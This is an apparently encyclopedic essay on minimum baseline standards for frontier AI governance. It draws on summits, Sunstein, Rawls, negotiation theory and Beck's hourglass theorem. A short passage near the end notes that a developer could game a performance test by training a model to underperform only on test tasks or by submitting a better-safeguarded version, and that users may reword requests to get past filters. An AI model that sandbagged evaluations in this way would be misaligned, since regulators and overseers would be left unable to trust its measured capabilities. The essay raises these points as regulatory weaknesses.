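# Minimum baseline standards as an alternative to consensus in governing AI development

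## What a minimum baseline is and why it is proposed for AI

A minimum baseline standard is a requirement that everyone it covers must meet and that anyone may exceed. Building codes, food hygiene rules and minimum wages work this way. People propose baselines for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies, governments and researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is, who should benefit from it and how fast it should advance, and they show few signs of settling any of this soon. A baseline, or floor, would set a few requirements that every developer must meet now and leave the wider disagreements open.

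A baseline can be binding or voluntary. A public authority can enforce a binding baseline with penalties, orders or loss of market access. A voluntary baseline applies only to companies that choose to accept it, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Both kinds already exist for AI. Leading developers made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and California and the European Union, among others, have written some duties into law.

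### Floors, ceilings and bans

A rule might require every new car to be able to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. Makers could choose their own brakes, and they would be free to build cars that stop in 40 metres and advertise the fact. People who want fewer cars on the road and people who want faster ones could both accept the rule without giving up anything in that larger dispute.

Other kinds of rule look similar and work differently, as the same example shows.

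| Instrument | For car brakes | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Every new car must stop within 70 metres; makers may do better | Every covered developer must test for certain severe risks before release, and may test for more |
| Target | The industry aims for an average of 60 metres within five years | Developers aim to halve the rate at which users get past their safeguards |
| Best practice | A guide describes the brakes that the best makers fit | A guide describes how the most careful companies test their models |
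| Ceiling | No state may demand a stop shorter than 70 metres | No state may demand more testing than federal law does |
| Ban | Nobody may sell this type of car | Nobody may build AI above a certain level of ability |
| Licence | Nobody may sell a car until an authority approves it | Nobody may release a model until an authority approves it |

These categories overlap in practice. A licence usually contains a baseline, since the authority needs requirements to check an application against. But a licence also requires the developer to get permission before going ahead, whereas under a plain baseline the developer goes ahead and answers for any failure. A single law can be both a floor and a ceiling if it sets a national minimum and displaces stricter state laws, an effect American lawyers call preemption. A lawmaker could also word a ban as a minimum requirement ("build nothing above this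 level"), but that would decide the question a baseline is supposed to leave undecided.

Best practice can become a baseline over time. In *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, the political scientist Schiff (2026) sorts the instruments of AI governance by how binding they are. Laws are mandatory. Technical standards are voluntary, but become mandatory in effect once a law refers to them. Guidance on best practice is entirely voluntary, though Schiff warns that instruments move between categories.

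### Frontier developers and how the law finds them

Most proposals for an AI baseline target a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single such model can write software, summarize a contract and explain a medical result. Lawmakers usually identify these companies by the computation used to train a model and by the company's spending or revenue, so the rules normally don't cover a university group or start-up that adapts someone else's model.

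A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10<sup>26</sup> in California's law. Compute thresholds are convenient because a developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts. But training computation is only a rough indicator of what a model can do, so a more efficient training method can produce a dangerous ability below the threshold. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, mentions a proposal to name the features that matter, such as computation and the size of the data set, without fixing a number for each. Such a rule would go out of date more slowly, but it would give companies less of the certainty they ask for.

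A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, shown in tests, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a company might write that it will not release a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen until it has blocked that use and secured the model against theft. A law can require every frontier developer to publish such a framework and follow it. This is an unusual minimum standard because the developer writes much of the content, so a company can comply fully with a framework that is inadequate.

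### What "consensus" means

Advocates offer the baseline as an alternative to consensus, and the word has at least three meanings in this debate.

Among states it often means unanimity. Every government with a vote has to say yes, and a single refusal blocks the decision.

Standards bodies, the organizations in which engineers, companies and officials write technical specifications, use a weaker rule. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" (Electropedia, *consensus*, 2013). Only opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests" counts, and the process must try to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity". A participant can therefore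 dislike a standard, or object and then drop the objection, without blocking it. Whether a standard passes can depend heavily on who decides which interests are important and which issues are substantial.

The third meaning of consensus is broad social agreement on questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable, what a good future with AI would look like, and whose interests come first. No voting procedure produces this agreement, and a society can pass laws for decades without it.

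A baseline depends on these kinds of consensus to different degrees. Like the brake rule, it doesn't need agreement on values, and it doesn't need unanimity wherever some authority can act by majority. It may still depend on consensus in the standards bodies' sense, because those bodies may end up writing its technical details, and they are slow. Schiff's chapter on standards describes cycles of proposals, reviews and ballots that often take several years, while AI companies release new designs within months. The delay is partly deliberate, since wide consultation gives a standard its legitimacy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar complaint about political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello, and notes that AI models now do most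 of the programming at the leading AI companies, when four years earlier they could hardly write one sensible line of code.

### The camps

Speed would matter less if the parties were close together. They aren't, and some of them disagree about what the problem is.

Advocates of a pause or a ban believe that the most advanced AI systems are too dangerous to build now, or ever. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in every area. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to act before another warning shot. The same week, in September 2026, American lawmakers presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Calls for a halt continued in late November,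 after the head of Meta warned that superintelligence was arriving (Common Dreams, 2026, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

Supporters of safety regulation expect development to continue and want safeguards to keep up with it. In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately slowing the rate at which the best models improve. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, says in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that many in the industry think an indefinite pause is impractical because someone will eventually invent whatever can be invented, but that slowing down a little might give people time to get the safeguards right. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the leaders' talk of pacing and coordination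 but asked for practical solutions (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

People concerned with present harms focus on what AI companies are already doing to workers, neighbourhoods and electricity bills. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, wants local communities to keep their power over the industry. Its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) attacks a bill in Congress for stripping local, state and Tribal authorities of the few powers they have, and for speeding up data centre construction in return for token protection for electricity customers. Many in this camp distrust the talk of extinction. A November 2026 entry in the institute's *Press Archives* describes its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointing to established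 methods of risk assessment. The camp is divided on this, though, and Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) criticises the many on the left who dismiss the warnings as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that inflates AI's power and so helps the companies that sell it.

People who want fast AI development see delay as the larger danger, whether to growth or to America's lead. President Trump has promised not to "stifle" the technology. In September 2026 his administration got six large companies to agree to a one-page voluntary safety accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, takes a milder version of this position in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026).

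These positions differ in more than how strict they are. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears data centres may both want to restrain the same company but reject each other's reasons. A supporter of fast development may accept safety tests but refuse any slowdown. In a chapter on future trends, Schiff finds agreement on general goals, such as balancing innovation against social protection, but strong disagreement on the design of actual rules. The disputes are over whether a central authority or many local ones should be in charge, how heavily to enforce, whether rules should be stable or easy to change, whether companies or the public should lead, and how many kinds of harm to cover.

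### Paris and New Delhi

Two international summits show what happens when governments seek general agreement on AI. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the hosts proposed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its aims were hard to object to. Signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", the German broadcaster DW (2025) reported. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed, including China, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The United States and the United Kingdom declined.

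The United States and Britain declined for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against "excessive regulation" that would deter innovation, while a British spokesperson complained that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance". A firmer text might have brought in Britain but would have pushed the Americans further away, and a looser one would have done the reverse. Both governments refused even though the text was a statement of principles that carried no fines or legal duties.

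A year later the next summit in the series, in New Delhi, did much better on signatures. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) put the number of endorsements at 88. A few days later, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* (Global Government Forum, 2026) put it at 89 countries and the European Union. The official list, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the text, has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations fund for agriculture. The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

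The wording of the New Delhi Declaration explains much of this. In each of its seven thematic parts, the signatories "take note of" or "recognize" at least one initiative that they describe as voluntary. The part on security mentions "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, but it contains no test that a developer must run and no level of danger at which anyone must stop. Nothing in the declaration requires developers to change what they do. Fortune (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The summits also differed in other ways, including host, theme and political moment, so the wording doesn't fully explain the longer list of signatories.

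### The claim for a floor

The argument for a baseline is that it can fall between these two results, needing less agreement than a full settlement of the AI dispute while still changing what developers do. Either is easy to achieve alone. New Delhi needed little agreement because it required nothing, and a worldwide ban on superintelligence would certainly change what developers do if it were adopted. Doing both is difficult because every requirement that would change a company's behaviour gives somebody a reason to object.

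Agreement on a minimum baseline may be possible because people can support the same rule for unrelated reasons. For example, someone who fears a catastrophe and someone who wants compensation for ordinary victims can both support a duty to report serious accidents, without ever discussing catastrophic risk.

Competition is another reason for a minimum baseline. Martin describes the leading companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain if all held back but loses if it holds back alone. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which adds to the pressure not to slow down. A common minimum gives each company that assurance for the precautions it covers, provided that it binds the company's main rivals and that somebody checks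 compliance. A company that wants to spend three weeks testing a model can then do so without giving a competitor a three-week advantage.

Schiff makes a related argument about "satisficing", a term from decision theory for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. He advises organizations struggling to choose among hundreds of AI standards to adopt ones that meet the key ethical and legal criteria and build on them later. This advice also applies fairly well to lawmakers who cannot agree on a complete regime, though they face the same risk he admits, that "good enough" becomes an excuse for doing very little.

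A minimum baseline still requires some agreement. Even the brake rule needs a decision on whether the road is wet or dry and whether the car is full or empty, and a carmaker with weak brakes has a stake in both choices. For AI, people have to settle which companies the baseline covers, which risks count, what a valid test is, who reads the results and what happens to a developer that fails. Some will oppose any baseline on principle. A campaigner who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous to build may see a testing requirement as permission to build it, while an advocate of fast development may see it as the first of many requirements. A baseline can pass without their support, but it needs a majority in a legislature or the backing of enough governments that developers can't simply avoid their markets.

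## How much agreement a baseline needs

The case for a baseline without consensus is that parties who disagree about the ends of AI policy can still accept the same requirement, each for its own reasons. A legislature or a group of governments can then adopt that requirement without resolving the disagreement.

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "accept", which implies a comparison. A party accepts R when it prefers R to what will happen if the talks fail, even if it dislikes R. An AI company that otherwise expects no regulation will accept very little, but it will accept much more if it otherwise expects a different law in every American state.

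The argument also needs a premise about who decides. If everyone must consent, the parties can adopt only a rule that each of them prefers to no agreement. Adding a party can shrink the set of such rules but never enlarge it. If a majority can decide, only a majority has to prefer the rule to no agreement. The argument can therefore succeed for a rule R in a legislature that decides by majority and fail for the same rule at a summit that requires unanimity.

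### Agreement on a rule without agreement on the reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has given the best-known account of how people accept the same rule for different reasons. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) argues that law is possible among people who disagree sharply about basic values because they make "incompletely theorized agreements". They agree on a result and on a narrow, low-level reason for it, without trying to agree on deeper principles. Some supporters of a law on endangered species believe that people have duties to nature itself, while others want stable ecosystems or hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. People can also agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense, and that it applies to a particular driver, without a theory of criminal punishment.

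Sunstein's most useful example for AI is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others urged them to choose sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in punishment to changes in crime. The commission gave up on both theories and started from the average sentences judges had been handing down, departing from them where it could state a specific reason. Stephen Breyer, a member of the commission who later joined the Supreme Court, said there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions".

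An AI regulator could do much the same by starting from the tests that the leading companies already run. But a rule can be widely agreed on and still be bad. Sunstein admits that the commission may have copied the ignorance or prejudice of past judges into its guidelines, and an AI baseline built on current practice would omit whatever the companies now neglect.

He also sees advantages beyond reaching a decision. People who lose a dispute over a narrow rule "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has rejected their whole outlook and they may win the next dispute. Rules that don't depend on a grand theory are easier to revise when new facts come in. They also suit people with little time, who would otherwise have to settle the philosophical questions before acting.

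Most of this concerns judges, who have to decide the case before them, whereas a legislature that can't agree on an AI law can pass nothing. The camp that wanted no law then wins by default, so in politics one side often has less reason to look for common ground. The method does work outside courts, since Sunstein also cites statutes, such as those protecting endangered species and trade unions.

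A baseline also has to be an agreement on particulars. People often endorse a general principle but disagree about what follows from it, as when they all condemn murder but disagree about abortion. Legislators agree in this general way when they create an agency and tell it to make regulation "feasible" or to leave "a margin of safety", and someone who took no part in the agreement then has to decide what those words mean. The New Delhi declaration is also a general agreement. Sunstein (1995) writes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular. In AI, people who disagree about the word "safe" might instead argue about whether developers must test a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen.

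Scholars of AI policy have borrowed the idea to reconcile people who work on near-term harms, such as biased algorithms, with people who work on long-term dangers from far more capable systems. They reserve it for urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement looks intractable. For example, both groups could support policies against AI-made disinformation, one to protect public debate now and the other because it thinks a society unable to tell what is true will handle later AI systems badly. They might also agree on limits on military AI and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. Similarly, during the Cold War, natural and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles stuck to concrete policy goals and helped create the conditions for the 1972 treaty.

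The same scholars see dangers in the method that also apply to a baseline. Because the parties never examine their deeper differences, they don't know where their agreement ends, and it may collapse over an unforeseen question. Quick agreement on one policy can end a discussion that would have led everyone to a better one. A careless agreement may settle on a vague phrase such as "responsible development" instead of naming the required tests. The proposal is also a fairly easy test of the idea, because both groups already want AI policy, whereas a baseline has to win over or outvote people who would prefer none.

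### Overlapping consensus

The philosopher John Rawls worked on a similar but more abstract problem. He expected citizens of a free society always to hold different religious, moral and philosophical doctrines. In what he called an overlapping consensus, they still endorse the same political conception of justice, each on the basis of their own doctrine, and use it to judge the basic institutions they share. For example, a Catholic, a Kantian and a utilitarian might all support freedom of conscience for different reasons.

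Sunstein says in a footnote that his interest is almost the reverse of Rawls's. Rawls is mainly interested in how people who disagree about particulars can agree on abstractions, while Sunstein is interested in how people who disagree about general principles can agree on individual cases. An AI baseline is much closer to Sunstein's kind of agreement, because people can support a specific rule, such as a duty to report an accident within a fixed number of days, without sharing a conception of justice.

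Rawls still raises the problem of how long agreement on a baseline will last. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) argues that a political order can't be stable if its justification rests only on the interests of individuals or groups. He calls such an arrangement a mere *modus vivendi*, a truce that is "dependent on a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". He is writing about constitutions, which have to last for generations, and a rule about AI testing can be less durable. But much of the industry's support for a baseline does look like a truce. A developer that favours mandatory testing because it binds rivals loses this reason if it pulls far ahead of them or if a foreign rival escapes the rule, while someone who favours testing because it protects the public keeps their reason in both cases. A voluntary baseline lasts only as long as companies want it to, but a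 binding law can survive some companies changing their minds, because repealing it takes votes.

### Incident reporting and a compute cap

Whether people can accept the same rule for different reasons depends heavily on the rule. The table covers a duty to report serious incidents and a compute cap, which limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. It lists reasons each camp could give in line with its stated aims.

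| Camp | Reason to accept incident reporting | Reason to accept a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or ban | Reports could give early warning that developers are losing control | A cap stops larger training runs |
| Safety regulation | Reports show which safeguards fail | A cap might buy time for safety work, if rivals obey it too |
| Present harms | Reports document injuries and help victims seek redress | A cap might reduce demand for data centres and power |
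| Fast development | Reports help companies avoid each other's mistakes, at little cost | None |

Incident reporting works well as a baseline partly because it costs little, and partly because each camp can expect the reports to support its own view. Someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated, for example, should expect few serious reports. The parties would still have to decide whether near misses count, whether the duty covers incidents inside a company before release, and whether the public sees the reports or only the regulator does. Companies may also worry that their reports will be used in lawsuits or to justify stricter rules. But the parties can bargain over such terms, for example by setting a reporting deadline somewhere between three and thirty days, or by publishing summaries and keeping the details confidential.

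People who want fast AI development don't support a compute cap, because it decides how fast AI should develop, the question that divides them from everyone else. Even its possible supporters want different things from it. Someone who fears superintelligence wants a cap low enough to prevent it, while someone who worries about electricity bills has no reason to care about training compute as such and might prefer a rule about who pays for new power lines. Their agreement could disappear as soon as somebody proposed a specific limit. A legislature could still pass a cap if enough people came to want one, but that would be a victory for one side of the dispute.

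So the argument works best for a requirement that mainly affects matters outside the dispute, and existing AI laws already share several such requirements. People will have fewer independent reasons to support a requirement the more it changes the pace of AI or the distribution of its benefits.

### The least enthusiastic party

When governments negotiate, a requirement with many reasons behind it can still fail because of how they make decisions. Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist who studied how countries manage fishing in the north-east Atlantic, proposed what he called the law of the least ambitious program in 1980. According to Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), the law assumes that a decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, that states rationally judge each proposal by its expected consequences, and that each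 state cares only about its own gains and losses. If the states also consider the proposal separately from other business, they will adopt only what "the least enthusiastic party" will accept.

Suppose three governments are negotiating a minimum period of testing before a company may release a model. The first would accept anything up to twelve weeks, the second up to eight and the third up to two. If all three must agree, the minimum can't be longer than two weeks, although two of them would have accepted eight. If the third government rejected any minimum, there would be no agreement.

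Hovi and Sprinz argue that the law applies less widely than people often suppose, partly because many international bodies can make decisions by majority vote. The International Whaling Commission can amend its main schedule of rules by a three-fourths majority, and members of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, can ban trade in a species by a two-thirds majority. In the testing example, a majority vote could produce a minimum of eight weeks, provided the third government had agreed to be bound by such votes.

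Governments often don't vote even when the rules allow it. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of international environmental regimes, which recorded the formal decision rules and what governments did in practice. Unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal rules but 79% of the rules used in practice. Consensus alone rose from 20% to 58%, which accounts for the whole increase. Voting of all kinds fell from 28% to about 10%. The figures don't show why. Governments may not want to outvote a country whose cooperation they will need later. The threat of a vote may also persuade the last objector to give way, in which case the voting rule matters even when no vote is held.

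Replacing unanimity with majority voting can help end a deadlock. In the late 1980s, European governments were negotiating a requirement for catalytic converters, which remove pollutants from car exhaust. The decision had to be unanimous, and talks stalled over small cars because a sizeable group of countries was holding back. After the rule changed to majority voting, the governments agreed on an ambitious standard. The example is useful because the subject stayed the same while the rule changed, though Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors also contributed.

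Underdal narrowed his law in 1998, adding that only pivotal parties, those without which an agreement can't work, effectively have a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force even though the United States had repudiated it. For an agreement meant to cover all frontier developers, the United States and China are probably pivotal, since the leading companies are based there. Most other governments aren't, so their refusal would weaken the agreement much less.

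Compensation can also help overcome governments' reluctance. In the 1980s Britain was the least ambitious government in talks on the Large Combustion Plant Directive, a European law on pollution from power stations and other big furnaces. The other members compensated Britain's former allies, which left Britain isolated, and it eventually made concessions despite having a veto. Supporters of an AI agreement might likewise offer hesitant governments money or access to chips and models.

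Such offers give governments a reason to seem more reluctant than they are. The economists Topi Miettinen and Christoph Vanberg modelled negotiations in which parties can publicly commit to rejecting any deal that doesn't meet their demands. Turkey used this tactic before NATO voted on admitting Finland and Sweden. The two applicants agreed to lift arms embargoes and adopt counter-terrorism policies, and the United States authorized a sale of fighter jets. In the model, delays are worse when there are many parties and they meet infrequently, as is largely true of AI summits. But a rule that lets a decision pass against a single objector completely removes the incentive to posture, according to the Hanken School of Economics in *New study reveals why unanimity rule causes conflict and delays* (2025). This result is theoretical, and an AI agreement would still be at risk if the single objector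 were essential to it.

### What happens if the talks fail

A reversion rule determines what happens if negotiators fail to agree. Underdal's law assumes that each state then goes back to deciding for itself. In an established organization, the existing rule often stays in force instead. Hovi and Sprinz show that the party that likes a rule least, which could have vetoed its adoption, may then be unable to repeal it because the party that likes it most can veto the repeal.

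In 1990, for example, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have vetoed the United Nations sanctions on Iraq. Once the council had imposed them, lifting them took nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, so any one permanent member could keep them in place. Something similar happens in CITES, where removing a species from the strictest list takes two-thirds of the votes, so slightly more than a third can keep it there.

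When an existing rule continues by default, the order of voting can matter as much as the veto. Suppose two governments must agree unanimously to replace a weak testing rule. One wants four weeks of testing, the other wants two, and both prefer either option to the current rule. If they vote on four weeks first, the government that wants two vetoes it, knowing that the other will then accept two rather than keep the current rule. The reverse happens if they vote on two weeks first. The last proposal wins, so whoever sets the agenda has considerable power. Hovi and Sprinz get this result by assuming that neither side can credibly threaten to reject its second choice.

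A modest AI baseline may therefore be more valuable than its first version suggests, because opponents would need agreement to remove it. The same requirement makes an outdated baseline hard to change. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf observed that European policies tended to get worse as conditions changed, yet a single satisfied member could keep them in place. In aviation and shipping, governments avoid some of this problem through tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect unless enough countries object in time. Governments also have ways out of a baseline. A government can leave a treaty, usually more easily than it could leave the European Union, and a national legislature can repeal an ordinary law by the same majority that passed it.

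### The hourglass theorem

A result from computer science gives a more formal reason for a baseline to require little. The Internet works in layers, with physical networks such as Wi-Fi and Ethernet at the bottom and applications such as web browsers and email at the top. The Internet Protocol, a small set of common rules for passing data along, sits between them. Engineers draw this as an hourglass because many kinds of networks and applications meet at a thin waist. In *On The Hourglass Model*, Beck (2019) worked out what designers gain and lose by keeping the waist thin.

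Let S be a specification, which is a formal statement of what a layer guarantees. S₁ is weaker than S₂ if S₁ follows logically from S₂, written S₂ ⊢ S₁. A specification S supports another specification T if some program p correctly delivers T whenever S is correctly in place, written S ≺ₚ T. Let Π be the set of programs that people regard as acceptable. Beck then defines two sets:

- post(S) = {T | ∃p ∈ Π: S ≺ₚ T}, which contains everything that people could build on top of S
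- pre(S) = {T | ∃p ∈ Π: T ≺ₚ S}, which contains everything on top of which people could build S

According to the hourglass theorem, a weaker specification can run in every setting where a stronger one can, but it can support only uses that the stronger one can also support.

To prove this, suppose T is in post(S₁), so some program delivers T from S₁. Since S₂ guarantees everything S₁ does, the same program delivers T from S₂, so T is in post(S₂). Now suppose T is in pre(S₂), so some program delivers S₂ from T. That program also delivers S₁, which requires nothing beyond S₂, so T is in pre(S₁). Both steps depend on a lemma that Beck presents without proof, appealing to the reader's intuition.

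The weakest possible specification, one that guaranteed nothing, would run anywhere but be useless. Beck therefore adds a set N of necessary applications, which a design must make possible. A specification S is sufficient if N ⊆ post(S), and minimally sufficient if no strictly weaker specification is also sufficient. Designers should choose N first and then look for the weakest specification that still supports it.

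For an AI baseline, S is the rule, N is the set of goals it must achieve, and pre(S) contains the companies and legal systems able to follow the rule. Suppose the goal is for a regulator to learn about serious incidents within two weeks. A rule requiring a report within two weeks is enough. If the rule also required a certified officer to submit the report in a prescribed format, fewer companies might be able to follow it, and the regulator would not learn of incidents any sooner.

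The computer scientist draws the same lesson himself in *Minimal Sufficiency and AI Governance*, a reply in Communications of the ACM to an article that urged policymakers to strengthen every layer of the system that holds AI developers to account. He advises that a voluntary standard include only what its goal requires, because rules that are merely desirable can discourage adoption and make the standard less durable. He thinks this matters most for voluntary standards, because a company usually loses little by ignoring one.

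A weak AI baseline could spread widely and leave the people it doesn't protect to look for other remedies. Something similar happened with network address translation, which home Internet routers use to let several devices share one Internet address. With this technique, a computer outside the home can't normally start a connection to a device inside it. The Internet originally guaranteed such connections, and some applications, including pure peer-to-peer systems, need them. The technique spread almost everywhere anyway, and Beck suggests that its logical weakness may help explain why. People who needed the lost guarantee had to find workarounds.

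Some of this doesn't carry over from software to law. The set pre(S) contains the settings in which a specification could run, and under the theorem, weakening the specification never makes that set smaller. But a company that could easily report its incidents may still refuse to, and Beck treats the link between weak specifications and wide adoption as a hypothesis. In politics, weakening a rule can also lose supporters. Britain refused to sign in Paris partly because it thought the declaration lacked practical clarity, and a safety campaigner might back a strict test but reject a weak one as cover for the industry.

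The theorem also compares two rules only when one implies the other. A duty to publish a safety framework doesn't imply a duty to report incidents, or the reverse, so the theorem can't rank them. Beck acknowledges in *Minimal Sufficiency*, also in Communications of the ACM, that the ordering is only partial. Even for comparable rules, the theorem gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. According to *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022), a change in strength sometimes makes no difference to one side of the hourglass. A legislator could therefore cut a requirement, lose some protection and gain no new supporters. A rule's length also doesn't determine its strength, since "Build no AI" is short but very strong, and a long statute full of exemptions may require almost nothing.

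Formal specifications often leave out practical matters such as performance and security. A legal rule also has to work in practice. Somebody has to interpret it and check compliance, and a company can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. A requirement that looks unnecessary on paper, such as keeping test records for five years, may be needed to enforce the rest.

Finally, the theorem takes the necessary goals as given. Beck remarks in an earlier draft of the work, *On the Hourglass Model* (2016), that members of a community have a great incentive to get their own applications into N, the necessary set. Anyone writing an AI baseline would face the same pressure, with companies, campaigners and governments trying to add their own goals to the list and remove their rivals'.

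### Whether choosing the content reopens the dispute

A baseline is supposed to let people put aside their disagreement about ends. The main objection is that somebody has to choose what goes into it, and that choice seems to depend on those ends. A baseline that covers only catastrophic risks does nothing for people worried about jobs and electricity bills. A test that misses a dangerous ability one time in a hundred may satisfy someone who expects modest harm but be unacceptable to someone who expects extinction. So people continue the same dispute by arguing about definitions, thresholds and error rates.

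Legislators can hand these choices to technical experts, but that moves the disagreement without settling it. Mueller (2026) favours voluntary standards that anyone can help develop through an open process. He calls this the most promising "second-best" approach when ideal governance is out of reach. *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy*, which deals with Internet standards, warns that policymakers create a serious legitimacy problem when they delegate a contentious policy decision to a technical body that doesn't represent the public. Both positions could be right if legislators decided which risks to cover and engineers decided how to measure them. That division would be hard to maintain in practice, because the way engineers measure a model's ability to help with a pathogen partly determines how many models fail, and therefore how many releases the rule delays.

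The best reply is that the dispute does come back, but in a form that people can handle. Someone who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone and someone who thinks it is a fantasy can't compromise on that question, but they can agree on a deadline somewhere between three days and thirty. They can start from existing practice, as the Sentencing Commission did, and argue only about departures from it. They can trade a longer list of reportable incidents for more confidentiality. If they still can't agree, a majority can settle the point, and the losers give up a clause without having to change their view of AI.

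The laws and guidelines that Sunstein describes are some evidence for this reply, because their supporters never settled their deeper disagreements. But he picked those examples to illustrate successful agreements, so they don't show how often similar attempts fail.

The reply works for deadlines, formats and sample sizes, which people can adjust a little at a time. It works less well for deciding which harms count, because a baseline doesn't protect a group whose concern it leaves out. It fails when a detail is large enough to decide the dispute by itself. For example, a testing requirement that took two years to complete would amount to a pause, and people who want fast development would oppose it as one.

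Another problem is that widely accepted requirements tend to place little burden on reluctant parties, and some will also have little effect. Incident reporting, for example, helps a regulator learn what went wrong but doesn't by itself prevent anything. Its defenders can answer that the reports may change people's beliefs about the risks and so make a stricter rule possible later. For that to happen, the reports must be detailed enough to persuade people who doubt the risks, and those people must be able to read them.

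## What a baseline can require

To prevent harm as well as record it, a baseline has to affect how companies build or release their models. Lawmakers can prescribe a particular measure, set a level of performance, require a management process, or require only disclosure.

### Four forms of the same duty

The table applies each form to the same aim, which is to keep AI models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Its wording and numbers are only illustrations.

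| Form | How the duty might read |
|---|---|
| Prescribed measure | The developer must run a filter that blocks requests on a list of dangerous laboratory topics |
| Performance level | Novices using the model must not succeed at a set of harmless stand-in laboratory tasks more than 1.2 times as often as novices using a search engine |
| Management process | The developer must identify how its model could help someone make a biological weapon, test for this, choose safeguards, and repeat the exercise for each new model |
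| Disclosure | The developer must publish its tests, their results and its safeguards, or state that it has none |

A regulator that prescribes a measure has to know which safeguard works on every company's models and will keep working as the models change. Compliance is easy to check, because if the rule requires a filter, an inspector can see whether it is running. But a company can install the crudest filter that fits the description, and users may get past it by rewording their requests. A company with a better safeguard may have to run the required one anyway. Rules on oil tanker equipment also prescribe specific measures.

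Rules for car brakes set a performance level, such as a maximum stopping distance. The regulator needs to know how to measure stopping distance and what distance is acceptable, but not how brakes work. To set a similar rule for AI models that could help someone make biological weapons, the regulator needs a test that predicts real danger without requiring anyone to do anything dangerous. An inspector can repeat such a test, but a company can cheat by training the model to do badly only on the test tasks, or by submitting a version with stronger safeguards than the one it sells.

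Under a management requirement, the company works out most of the steps itself, and the regulator has to judge whether its process is competent. The regulator can check whether the company followed its own steps, but may be unable to tell whether they are any good. A company can evade the duty by merely producing paperwork, or by setting its danger threshold so high that no model reaches it.

American meat inspection moved to this form in 1997, as the political scientist Peter May describes in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004). Processors had to identify where contamination could occur, set limits and monitor them, while inspectors switched from finding problems to verifying plans. Many inspectors lacked the microbiology training to do this. One ground beef plant had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, when its owner recalled 19 million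 pounds of meat linked to an *E. coli* outbreak.

Disclosure requires the least knowledge from the regulator, who mainly has to decide which facts readers need. Checking that a document exists is easy, but checking that it is true requires access to the company's records. A company can write something vague or redact the important parts. It can also comply fully by admitting that it has no safeguards. Disclosure therefore prevents harm only if customers, investors, courts or lawmakers react to what they read.

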